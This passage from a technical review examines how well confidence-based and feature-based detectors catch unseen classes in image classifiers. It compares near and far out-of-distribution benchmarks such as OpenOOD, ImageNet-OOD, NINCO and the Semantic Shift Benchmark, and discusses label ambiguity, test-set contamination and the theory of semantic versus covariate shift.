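On CIFAR-100, the forest improved less on max logit and reached only 80.9% even when trained on all the classes. Garrepalli suggests that with more known classes, a new class is more likely to share features with one of them. His CIFAR-100 networks were also weak, with an accuracy of around 56%, so they may be part of the reason the forest didn't score higher.

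The forest's score is not a true ceiling either. In one CIFAR-10 comparison on identical features, a forest that only separated known from unknown inputs reached 89.5%, while one that also had to identify the known class reached 78.6%. If Garrepalli had run only the second forest, 21 points of error would have looked irreducible, although at least 11 of them could be removed. The score in the last row is instead too high because, by his description, the network also trained on the test pictures, which makes its features unrealistically good. The forest also learned from the same unknown classes it had to detect, so its score shows that the information exists but not that a detector could use it without such examples.

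### Familiar features that go missing

Max logit still reached 77.6% without any examples of the unknown classes. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose an explanation for such scores that also predicts where max-logit detectors fail. In their view, a max-logit detector flags a new object mainly because the object lacks features the network has learned to expect, not because the detector reacts to anything new in it.

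This fits the filtering that Pearce and colleagues described, and a count of active features supports it. A network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1 for pictures of those classes, and about 6 for pictures of the other four. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the known classes formed six clusters around a centre that the new classes mostly occupied. A linear probe can do badly when classes are arranged this way, though such plots distort distances.

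Lower activations could have come from the background, so Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belonged to the object. They used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators outlined each object. They trained a classifier on eight of its classes, including dogs, trains and bicycles, and held out seven, including cats, buses and motorbikes.

Dietterich and Guyer heavily blurred the object in each photograph of a known class and left the background alone. A feature that weakened under the blur must have responded at least partly to the object. Other features grew stronger, so they responded to something being absent. Dietterich and Guyer combined the direction of each feature's change with the sign of its weight to calculate how each group of features changed the logit of a new object compared with an average known one.

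For the photograph that the detector ranked as most novel, features that normally support the class responded weakly, which lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that count against the class when something is absent lowered it by another 1.1. Features that count against the class when they respond to something in the object, where a reaction to novelty would most likely appear, contributed 0.13.

The supporting features accounted for almost all the variation in the novelty score across the 857 photographs of new classes. The effect reversed for the photographs with the lowest novelty scores, which triggered the supporting features more strongly than an average member of the known class did. A max-logit detector scores such a photograph as more typical of the class than many of its real members.

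This is strong evidence that missing familiarity drives the score, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from features that respond only to unfamiliar objects. Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features by their response to known objects, so these features would have changed little under that blur and been left out of all four groups and their sums.

They also derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that hiding a known object should make it look new. When they replaced the known test photographs with blurred versions, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. Another was that max logit, which uses only the features relevant to each class, should beat Mahalanobis distance, which uses all of them. With ten known and ten new CIFAR-100 classes, max logit scored 75.7% and Mahalanobis distance 54.0%.

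The third prediction was that training on more classes would help. Dietterich and Guyer added the other 80 CIFAR-100 classes to the training set but still took the largest logit over the original ten. AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. New classes still triggered fewer features than known ones, and many features had become more specialised, so a new object was less likely to trigger them by accident. Feature overlap would also explain the improvement, since training on 80 more classes forces the network to learn distinctions that ten do not require. The result therefore supports both accounts without favouring either.

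The hypothesis implies a failure that doesn't depend on resemblance. If a photograph shows a dog beside a fox, the dog supplies all the familiar features, so the dog logit is high and the detector misses the fox. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects in a picture and then scoring each one separately.

### Label uncertainty is not novelty

A fox can also pass with lower confidence if enough known pictures score equally low. In the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, Dietterich (2021) listed four separate threats to a classifier: the input's features may be ambiguous, the training labels in that region may be noisy, there may be little training data nearby, or the input may belong to a class that was absent from training. Any of the four can accompany low confidence, but only the last involves a new class.

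ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs are ambiguous. One may show a desk, a keyboard and a mug, and any of those labels could be correct. Li and colleagues used existing human annotations to find photographs with more than one valid label. They tested four ordinary ImageNet classifiers and a much larger network pretrained on images from the internet. Across a variety of logit-based scores, the classifiers were clearly less certain about the multi-label photographs than about other ImageNet test pictures. The scores separated the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 60%.

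Max logit and energy also struggle on pictures with several objects, even though a tie between two classes need not lower either score. They may struggle because each object fills less of the frame and may be partly hidden, which could weaken its features and lower all the logits. The experiment does not isolate the cause.

Ambiguous known inputs can lower the threshold enough to let near-OOD inputs pass. Suppose 900 of 1,000 known inputs are clear, 100 are ambiguous, and every clear input scores above every ambiguous one. A threshold that accepts 950 of them rejects the 50 lowest-scoring ambiguous inputs and accepts the other 50. If near-OOD scores are distributed like those of the ambiguous inputs, half of the near-OOD inputs also pass, and FPR@95 is 50%.

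AUROC in this example is 95%. A clear known input always scores above a near-OOD input, and an ambiguous one does so half the time, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. This AUROC looks excellent, but by the other measure the detector accepts half of the near-OOD inputs. Rejecting 90% of them would also mean rejecting 90 of the 100 ambiguous known inputs.

More generally, if a share a of the known inputs is ambiguous and a is above 0.05, the detector accepts a share 1 − 0.05/a of near-OOD inputs. With 20% ambiguous inputs, that is 75%. With 5% or fewer, the threshold can exclude all the ambiguous inputs and, with them, all the near-OOD inputs. The example favors the detector by assuming that no near-OOD input scores as high as a clear known one. When features overlap, some near-OOD inputs can score that high.

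Mukhoti and colleagues deliberately created the same problem with a dataset that mixes clear and ambiguous digits. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model has low confidence on the ambiguous digits, so better training won't make it as confident on them as on the clear ones.

Pearce and colleagues reply that Mukhoti's group chose highly ambiguous tasks, whereas the standard small benchmarks contain little ambiguity. This is fair for MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the 4.2 points that Pearce and colleagues attribute to extrapolation and ambiguity together may not be typical of more ambiguous data. The multi-label photographs show that ImageNet naturally contains such data.

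Label uncertainty and novelty appear to be different quantities, because a method that improves the detection of one does not necessarily improve the detection of the other. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) tested this by including misclassified images of known classes, near-OOD images and far-OOD images in one benchmark. Its example of a near-OOD input is a leopard shown to a classifier for lions and tigers. Methods that worked well for catching errors on known classes did not do well on OOD inputs, and popular OOD methods could make errors on known classes harder to catch.

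### Newer and larger models

Scale considerably reduced the problem in Li and colleagues' tests, but the largest network still accepted about half of the new objects as known. That network was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained with the DINOv2 method on a very large collection of images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet, it accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD pictures with MSP and 45% with max logit, compared with 77% and 80% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The linear probe on ViT-G/14's features still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

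DINOv2 dates from 2023, and none of the experiments above covers a network released in 2025 or 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The reasoning about scores still applies, because inputs with the same features get the same score in any network, and a photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it is ambiguous however good the classifier is. How often current networks give a new class the same features as a known one would have to be measured.

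Such a measurement has become harder to interpret, because pretraining may already have included the supposedly new classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain some networks before they learn the standard thousand classes. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for those networks while their accuracy on known classes barely changed. A network pretrained on much of the internet may likewise have been trained on many examples of a class that is missing from its final label list.

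## How much worse is detection on near classes than on far ones?

The figures come mainly from OpenOOD v1.5. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 three times on each CIFAR dataset and averaged the results. For ImageNet, they used one pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives their AUROC values from 2023. OpenOOD's public leaderboard for the same benchmarks, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online that year.

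| Training set and network | MSP, near | MSP, far | Max logit, near | Max logit, far | Energy, near | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.0% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3% | 77.8% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 85.2% | 76.5% | 89.6% | 75.9% | 89.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the scores do about 3 to 4 points worse on the near sets (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) than on the far sets (handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes).

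On CIFAR-100, the far sets are the same four, but all three scores detect them slightly worse than the near ones. For MSP the difference is 2.5 points, much more than the variation between training runs. Several scores computed from the features of the same networks don't show this reversal, though one called SHE does (79.0% near, 76.9% far). KNN, which measures how far an input's features lie from their nearest neighbours in the training set, reaches 80.2% on the near sets and 82.4% on the far ones. Mahalanobis distance does worse overall, but it too is better on the far sets (58.7% near, 69.4% far). The features of the far pictures therefore differ from those of the training set in ways that the logits largely don't reflect.

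The gap is widest on ImageNet, at 9 points for MSP and 13 to 14 for the other two scores. Some gap was bound to appear there because Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by detector performance. They grouped the CIFAR sets by content, which did not guarantee that detection would be worse on near classes, and the direction of the gap varied.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, withdrew a finding because of a similar circularity. An earlier version of the paper compared ordinary detectors with a classifier trained on labelled OOD examples, and reported that the classifier's advantage grew as the OOD data came nearer, with a correlation of −0.79. But nearness was measured by a detector's score. When Balachandran used a measure that involved no detector, the correlation shrank to −0.035.

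### Where newer scores help, and how much still gets through

The ImageNet groups are more useful for comparing methods, since every method is tested on the same sets. Max logit beats MSP by 4.3 points on the far group but only 0.4 on the near group. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing the logits, gains 8.4 points on the far group and 1.4 on the near group. ASH, which discards most of an input's activations and adjusts the rest, gains 10.5 points on the far group and 2.2 on the near group.

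Zhang and colleagues found that, among the methods they tested, those that did better on far sets usually did better on near sets too, but by less. They suggest this is because near detection is harder and because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far sets. If the second reason matters, the gap partly reflects researchers' focus on far sets.

More accurate classifiers did not close the gap either. Two vision transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, against 76% for the ResNet-50, but showed no clear advantage in detection. CLIP, used without further training, substantially improved far detection but had mixed results on near detection. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features improved both near and far detection.

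An AUROC of 76% gives little sense of how many near inputs a detector accepts. For a rough conversion, suppose that known and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of equal width, with means d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random known score and a random unfamiliar one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs lies 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, which gives

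FPR@95 = Φ(1.645 − √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)).

For MSP on ImageNet, this predicts that the detector accepts 74% of near inputs and 57% of far ones. These are only rough estimates, because real scores don't exactly follow a bell curve.

Detection is similarly poor when measured directly. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet, including ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional design. The average FPR@95 for MSP, entropy, max logit and energy was above 60%. Their other ImageNet experiments draw unfamiliar images from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. If the average covers these three sets, it mixes near and far inputs and probably understates the rate for near ones.

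### A test set from the same source as ImageNet

Near and far sets also differ in where their images come from. Each of OpenOOD's near groups includes a set from the same source as the training data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images. Far sets usually come from other sources, so a detector can score higher on them by reacting to resolution or framing. In extreme cases, obvious processing artifacts make detection trivial, and Zhang and colleagues left out two popular sets for that reason.

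Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove this advantage. They argue that the usual far sets for ImageNet, such as Textures and iNaturalist, cover narrow domains, and that even varied sets such as OpenImage-O may differ from ImageNet in ways detectors can exploit. Test sets drawn from the larger ImageNet-21K collection avoid most of that difference but often include known classes by mistake. One such set includes "pastry dough" as a new class, although "dough" is a training class. Another includes "basin" as a new class, but many basin pictures look just like those in the training class "lakeside".

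To avoid such mistakes, Yang and colleagues removed classes from ImageNet-21K in several steps. The dataset's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. The researchers first removed the thousand training classes and every broader or narrower class, because a picture labeled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is a training class. Then they removed all living things, because the tree mixes biological groups with everyday ones and misses some connections between them. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't linked to "cattle".

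They also removed classes that a network could reasonably treat as part of a known one, such as cats in their example of a classifier for dogs and vehicles. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from the training classes. They wanted to avoid classes like "aqualung", because nearly all its pictures show a diver wearing one and "scuba diver" is a training class. Finally, they spent 6 more hours removing mislabelled pictures. The finished set has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

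The exclusions limit what ImageNet-OOD can measure. It contains no animals, although many ImageNet classes are animals. The later steps also removed other classes likely to share features with known ones. It therefore tests unseen classes from the same source as the known ones, but these need not be the closest. SSB-hard, which is in OpenOOD's near group, comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes unseen classes chosen for their closeness to known ones.

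Yang and colleagues compared results on ImageNet-OOD with results on OpenImage-O. Wang (2022), in *ViM Out of Distribution With Virtual Logit Matching*, describes OpenImage-O as 17,632 pictures, each with its labels checked by hand. The same paper proposes ViM, a score that combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features deviate from the main directions of the training features. The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks, with ordinary ImageNet test pictures as the known inputs. ASH-B is a variant of ASH, and max cosine uses the angle between the features and the nearest class weight vector.

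| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 4.8 |
| Max logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 7.4 |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 7.7 |
| Max cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 5.1 |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 9.1 |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 10.6 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B leads MSP by 5.5 points and ViM leads it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM ties with MSP and ASH-B is slightly behind. The best score there, max cosine, is less than a point ahead of MSP. Mahalanobis distance (64.8%), ReAct (63.4%) and KNN (59.3%) do much worse than MSP.

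Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer methods outperformed older ones on earlier sets largely because of differences other than the new classes. Their separate tests with altered pictures of known classes support this, but the table alone can't establish it. The two sets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD's include no living things, so the choice of classes could explain some of the drop.

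ReAct's poor result should also be treated with caution, because ReAct beat MSP on both the near and far groups on OpenOOD's single ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues used settings that each method's inventors had chosen on ImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues tuned them for OpenOOD on separate validation images. Settings that suit one network may not suit the other twelve, and an average over all 13 hides this. The near results for ASH are harder to dismiss, because its lead over MSP was also small in OpenOOD, which used tuned settings and different test sets.

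### Known objects among the unfamiliar pictures

Some of the detectors' apparent errors may be errors in the test sets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the sets that researchers use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet. According to Balachandran's summary of the findings, more than half the pictures in some widely used sets contain objects from known classes. If a detector accepts a photograph of a dog from such a set, the benchmark counts the correct decision as a mistake.

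This contamination normally lowers the measured score. Suppose a share c of the "unfamiliar" pictures really shows known classes, and the detector scores them like other known pictures. It then ranks them correctly, by the benchmark's labels, only half the time. If A is the AUROC on the truly unfamiliar pictures, the measured value is

(1 − c) A + 0.5c.

If A is 90% and half the pictures are contaminated, the measured AUROC is 70%. FPR@95 rises too, because the detector accepts 95% of the contaminated pictures. A true FPR@95 of 40% would appear as 67.5%. Contamination also shrinks differences between methods, so in this example a real AUROC lead of 4 points would appear as 2.

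Contamination can even reverse a ranking of detectors. If the contaminated pictures come from another source, a detector that reacts to the source rejects more of them, and the benchmark scores it higher for rejecting known objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues released a cleaned alternative called NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked pictures, which Zhang and colleagues include in OpenOOD's near group. Bitterwolf's group tested eleven detectors on NINCO with many networks, and many of the detectors could not consistently beat MSP. Pretraining on larger datasets generally helped, though the kind of pretraining mattered a great deal. The group also tested simple inputs of the sort a camera failure could produce. Surprisingly many detectors struggled with these, especially ones that did well on natural pictures, so good results on the usual far sets don't guarantee that a detector will catch every input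 far from the training data.

Contamination can widen or narrow the measured gap between near and far sets, depending on which group contains more of it. Near sets are at greater risk when they come from ImageNet's own collection, and contamination there would exaggerate the gap. But far sets can contain known objects too. Wang notes that people labeled whole tags in Textures and iNaturalist as OOD instead of checking each picture. A picture tagged "striped" could show a tiger, which is a training class, and this would make far detection look worse than it is. For its CIFAR benchmarks, OpenOOD removed 1,203 overlapping pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a near set, and 1,305 from the set of scenes, a far set.

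Contamination is less likely to affect the comparison between OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD, because people checked the images in both sets by hand. MSP still dropped 4.8 points between them, and contamination is unlikely to explain that drop. The drop is about half of OpenOOD's 9-point gap for MSP, but the two comparisons use different networks and test sets, so the other half can't be attributed to contamination.

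### A trained class labelled as new

Balachandran describes a different error, which can push a feature-based detector's score below chance. The Tobacco benchmark sorts documents into types such as memos, forms and résumés. In one test, memos served as the near-OOD class even though the network had trained on them. Their training examples were also in the data Balachandran used to fit the detector, from which it learned what familiar documents look like.

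The detector then scored memos as more familiar than the other test documents about two thirds of the time, an AUROC of 32.6%. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary features rose from 55.5% to 93.7%, and the AUROC for KNN rose from 63.4% to 92.4%.

Unlike MSP, max logit and energy, these detectors all fit a description of the training data. The same mistake should still lower the AUROC of those three scores, because training makes the network confident on every class it learns. If memos score like any other known class, the AUROC is about 50%. It would fall further only if memos were easier for the network to classify than the other known classes.

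Balachandran proposes a test for this leak that doesn't require retraining the network. A linear classifier given the labels should separate a leaked class from the others almost perfectly, because the network was trained to separate them, while detectors without those labels do badly. The test flags a leak when the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the better of Mahalanobis distance and KNN stays below 65%. In a text experiment, the ordinary detectors also did badly on a truly new class, a newsgroup on Mac hardware, but the linear classifier reached only 88%, so the test did not flag a leak.

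In trials with deliberately leaked classes, the test detected 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", one in a convolutional network and the other in a transformer. The trials used only four networks, so the error rates are uncertain.

Balachandran applied the test to 24 standard pairings of training and test sets. It raised one alarm, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, and this was a false alarm. Balachandran explains that the broad CIFAR-10 categories fall within the range of features that the finer CIFAR-100 classes already cover. This kind of leak therefore probably doesn't explain the CIFAR results in OpenOOD. The audit did not include the ImageNet benchmarks.

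A benchmark can pass the test and still be flawed, because the test checks for trained classes in the data used to fit the detector and can miss known objects in the test pictures. One pairing that passed used STL-10 as unfamiliar data for a CIFAR-10 network. STL-10 shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so most of its pictures are covariate-shifted ID inputs, although Balachandran calls the dataset near-OOD. The better of the two detectors separated STL-10 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 77% on one network and 80% on the other, and rejecting the covariate-shifted pictures counted as a success.

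## What happens when the unseen classes are close variants of the trained ones?

The Airbus A330-200 and A330-300 differ mainly in fuselage length, and two bird species may differ only in the colour of their feet. When a classifier trained on one member of such a pair is given the other, whether its confidence score falls depends largely on whether it already uses the attribute that distinguishes them.

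Suppose a network is trained to classify three species of gull and has features for bill, leg and breast colour, each with a value of 2 or −2. Bill and leg colour together identify the species. All three species have pale breasts, so the network gives breast colour no weight. The output weights are (1, 1, 0) for species A, (1, −1, 0) for B and (−1, 1, 0) for C.

| Gull | Bill, legs, breast | Logits for A, B, C | MSP | Max logit |
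|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 4 |
| Unseen, new combination of bill and legs | −2, −2, 2 | −4, 0, 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Unseen, new breast colour | 2, 2, −2 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 4 |

Both scores flag the gull with the new combination but miss the one with the new breast colour, just as they missed the fox's red coat in the earlier example.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

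In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to measure how detection changes as unseen classes become more similar to the trained ones. They preferred datasets in which every class is a variant of one thing, such as a bird species or a car model. A network trained on a hundred bird species has a good basis for learning which differences separate one species from another. If a network is trained only on airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks and then flags a bee as unseen, it may be responding to the new object or only to low-level properties of the image.

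The bird photographs come from CUB, which covers 200 species and labels each photograph for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues computed how often each attribute occurs in each species and used the cosine similarity of these frequencies to measure how alike two species are. They rated an unseen species as harder the more it resembled its closest trained species. They then drew a million random sets of 100 training species and kept the set that gave the hardest test.

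The aircraft splits are based on the hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant. Easy unseen variants come from a manufacturer that is absent from training. Medium ones share a manufacturer with a trained variant but not a family, and hard ones share the family, like the two Airbuses. For cars, easy classes share only the make with a trained class, while harder ones share the make and model but differ in body type or year. The ImageNet splits are based on each candidate class's total distance to the thousand training classes in the WordNet tree, with a thousand classes each in the near and far sets.

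In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) reran the benchmark with ResNet-50 networks. The table gives their results for max logit, averaged over five runs. The hard column includes the medium classes.

| Data | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% | 9.0 |
| Cars | 94.0% | 82.2% | 11.8 |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.6% | 8.1 |
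| ImageNet | 80.3% | 75.1% | 5.2 |

A threshold that accepts 95% of known birds would accept about 48% of the easy unseen birds and 69% of the hard ones, using the same rough bell-curve conversion applied earlier to ImageNet. MSP scored 79.4% on the hard birds and 75.0% on the hard ImageNet classes, practically the same as max logit.

Merging the medium and hard classes hides how poor detection is on the closest variants. Vaze and colleagues reported them separately only for average precision, which is roughly the share of rejected inputs that are truly new, averaged over thresholds. On birds, max logit scored 67.1% for easy species, 58.2% for medium and 47.2% for hard. Unseen birds are about a quarter of the images in each test, so random guessing would score about 25%.

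The car and ImageNet splits are less trustworthy measures of closeness. Vaze and colleagues call the car splits the most difficult to define, because the hierarchy in the class names need not match how the cars look. If a maker changed nothing visible between two model years, no detector could tell them apart. In the ImageNet split, an unseen class that closely resembles one training class can still land in the easy set because it is far from the other 999. This may partly explain why the gap is narrowest on ImageNet.

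### Does a more accurate classifier detect variants better?

Vaze and colleagues claim that classifiers that are better at telling known classes apart are also better at detecting new ones. On the small benchmarks standard at the time, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. But this figure combines results from several datasets, from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy and AUROC are both high on easy datasets and low on difficult ones, so they could be strongly correlated even if improving a classifier did not improve detection.

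Their experiment on only Tiny ImageNet is better evidence. Longer training, stronger image augmentation and other standard improvements raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the AUROC of max logit rose from 69.6% to 83.0%.

Vaze and colleagues also compared many architectures on ImageNet, where the correlation was 0.88 on the hard split and 0.63 on the easy one. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. So the relationship holds on hard classes, at least for ImageNet. They don't report correlations for birds, cars or aircraft.

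One of their two explanations is based on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Training with cross-entropy encourages calibration, so a classifier with a lower test error should also have low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. This argument is weak for new classes, because calibration on inputs like those in training does not guarantee calibration on other inputs.

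The other explanation rests on their observation that the feature vectors of known CIFAR-10 classes grew much longer during training than those of unseen classes. Longer vectors reduce the loss on pictures that the network classifies correctly but increase the loss from mistakes on difficult pictures, so training keeps the vectors of difficult pictures short. A better classifier lengthens the vectors of more known pictures, while those of unseen classes tend to stay short, like those of difficult pictures. This fits the shorter feature vectors that Pearce and colleagues found for unfamiliar photographs.

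A high correlation doesn't mean that raising accuracy can solve the problem. Vaze and colleagues' car classifier correctly identified 97.1% of the known cars, leaving fewer than 3 points to gain, yet the AUROC on hard cars in the later run was only 82.2%.

Accuracy is also a poor predictor of detection performance when the training method changes. Vaze and colleagues compared ordinary training with ARPL, which learns a reference point for each class to represent everything outside that class. The two bird classifiers had almost the same accuracy (86.2% and 85.9%), but ordinary training with max logit scored 3.8 points higher on the hard species.

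Wang and colleagues remark in passing that accuracy and detection rise together on small datasets but move in opposite directions on large ones. This need not conflict with the correlation of 0.88, which came from comparing architectures, because their large-scale tests compare training methods and scores on one architecture.

Their CIFAR-10 figures don't show a simple positive relationship between accuracy and AUROC either. A version of ARPL that adds artificial confusing examples reached 91.0% accuracy, against 95.5% for ordinary training, but max logit's AUROC on six outside datasets was slightly higher with it (95.1% against 94.4%). Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, raised accuracy to 95.8% but cut AUROC on those six datasets to 86.6%. On four benchmarks whose unseen classes come from the same or a similar image collection, mixup left AUROC almost unchanged,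 at 90.7% against 90.3%.

Detection of close variants can also improve while accuracy stays level. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a training method based on distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The method raised AUROC by 1 to 2 points over the results of Vaze and colleagues on both the easy and hard splits for birds, cars and aircraft, while closed-set accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy therefore predicts detection well among similar networks with similar training, but much less well across training methods.

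### When is a variant a new class?

A cat can count as either a new class or an unusual animal for Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's dog-and-vehicle classifier. Vaze and colleagues give a similar example, in which the training classes are Labrador and British Shorthair and the unseen animals are a poodle and a hairless Sphynx cat. Both animals belong to new classes if the labels stand for breeds, but not if they stand for dogs and cats. Two classes are too few to show which reading is right, whereas training on a hundred bird species leaves little doubt that the labels stand for species.

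In *Semantic or Covariate?*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this ambiguity by defining semantic and covariate spaces. The semantic space is the span of the differences μ(i) − μ(j) between known classes, where μ(i) is the average feature vector of class i. The covariate space consists of the directions orthogonal to the semantic space. The same property can be semantic or covariate depending on the labels, so the background is covariate when the classes are objects but semantic when they are scenes.

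Suppose a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles has two features, fur and pointed ears. Dogs average (2, 0), vehicles (−2, 0) and cats (2, 3). The dog and vehicle averages differ by (4, 0), so only fur is semantic. Cats have the same average fur as dogs and differ from them on average only in pointed ears, which is a covariate feature.

Long and colleagues prove that in such a case the classifier's outputs for dogs and cats have identical distributions, so no score computed from those outputs can separate them. A weight on ear shape would only add noise when the classifier chooses between dog and vehicle, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero. More training pictures of dogs and vehicles would not help.

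The proof assumes that the classes form round Gaussian clouds of the same width and that a linear classifier can separate them. It also assumes that every class gets the same average probability throughout training, and that a feature tends to rise and fall with the probability of any class that gives it a positive weight. Long and colleagues checked the last two assumptions by experiment and acknowledge that they have no proof for more general training.

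They first tested the result on artificial data with four dimensions, only two of which distinguished the known classes. After training, the weights on those two dimensions were about 1.19 in magnitude and the rest were below 0.004. When an unseen class differed from a known one only in the unused dimensions, MSP's AUROC was about 51%. When the unseen class moved towards a boundary along one of the two useful dimensions, the AUROC was about 80%.

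They then trained two ResNet-18 networks on the same 100 dog breeds from ImageNet. The first had a separate class for each breed, while the second had a single "dog" class for all of them, along with 99 classes of other things. They tested how well each network could separate the trained breeds from 26 unseen ones.

| Score | Breeds as separate classes | Breeds merged into "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.2% | 50.8% |
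| Energy | 74.9% | 51.5% |
| KNN | 74.1% | 50.0% |

All ten detectors tested fell to about chance when the breeds were merged. With the network trained on the merged breeds, MSP still detected 20 unseen classes of other things with an AUROC of 82.4%, so the network had not simply failed to learn.

Long and colleagues state their conclusion for any post-hoc detector, but their theorem covers only detectors that use the classifier's output. They left methods that might manipulate the features out of the artificial test because the features there were the inputs themselves, so such a method could have detected the shift directly. KNN uses features, and its fall to 50.0% suggests that the merged network's features had lost the differences between breeds, or at least kept them in a form that nearest neighbours couldn't use.

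Long and colleagues propose "Tractable OOD", in which benchmarks count a class as OOD only if its average lies at least a set distance from the average of every known class in the semantic space. Distance alone doesn't ensure that confidence falls. If vehicles in the example above average (−2, −1), because they have no ears, the difference between dogs and vehicles becomes (4, 1), and pointed ears count slightly in favour of "dog". Cats, with their more pointed ears, then lie 0.73 further from the boundary than dogs. If each class spreads with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC of MSP for cats against dogs is about 30%, well below chance. In the artificial tests, by contrast, the unseen class always moved towards a boundary, where confidence drops.

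The definition also treats harmless and harmful acceptances alike. A network trained with dog breeds merged into one class is correct to accept an unseen beagle as a dog, so an AUROC of 50% isn't a failure in that case. But a dog-and-vehicle classifier makes an error when it accepts a cat as a dog, even if the geometry is the same. Leaving such cats out of a benchmark makes comparing detectors fairer, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know that the animal is a cat.

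The theory is consistent with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that training on more classes improves detection, and with a recent result on insects. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains on auxiliary species to learn a separate boundary around each known species. On a collection of Central American insects, the method reached a mean AUROC of 98.4% and an accuracy of 95.2% on the known species. These figures aren't comparable with the bird and aircraft scores, because those detectors had no auxiliary classes, and the mean may include weaker results on the closest species.

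### Grades instead of a line

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the question of what counts as OOD to the sorites paradox, in which grains are removed from a heap of sand one at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. They therefore measure how far each picture has shifted from the training data instead of deciding whether it is new. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, sorts 11.6 million pictures from ImageNet-21K into eight grades of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, relative to the standard thousand classes.

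The grades come from CLIP, which represents pictures and texts as comparable vectors. Long and colleagues wrote short texts that paired an object with a style, then trained a rotation of the vectors so that one half changed mainly with the object and the other mainly with the style. They applied the same rotation to pictures and measured each half's distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet. As a check, they classified ImageNet pictures using each half alone. Accuracy was 67.5% with the object half, close to the full vector's 70.1%, but only 7.3% with the style half.

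For a ResNet-50, the AUROC of MSP rose by an average of 5.6 points with each semantic grade away from the training classes. The rise was nearly linear (correlation 0.97), so the scores show no obvious point at which to separate known classes from new ones. The total rise over the seven steps is about 39 points, and since AUROC can't exceed 100%, MSP must be at roughly 61% or lower in the grade closest to the training classes. KNN gained 6.6 points per grade, ASH gained 5.6, and GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, gained 1.3.

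Part of this rise comes from known objects being counted as unfamiliar, as in other ImageNet test sets. The lowest grades include pictures labelled "African bush elephant", although "African elephant" is a training class, and pictures labelled "athlete" in which the athlete wears a T-shirt, another training class. MSP scored 68.0% on the whole collection and 79.5% on the part with larger semantic shifts, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of cleaner labels from that of the larger shifts.

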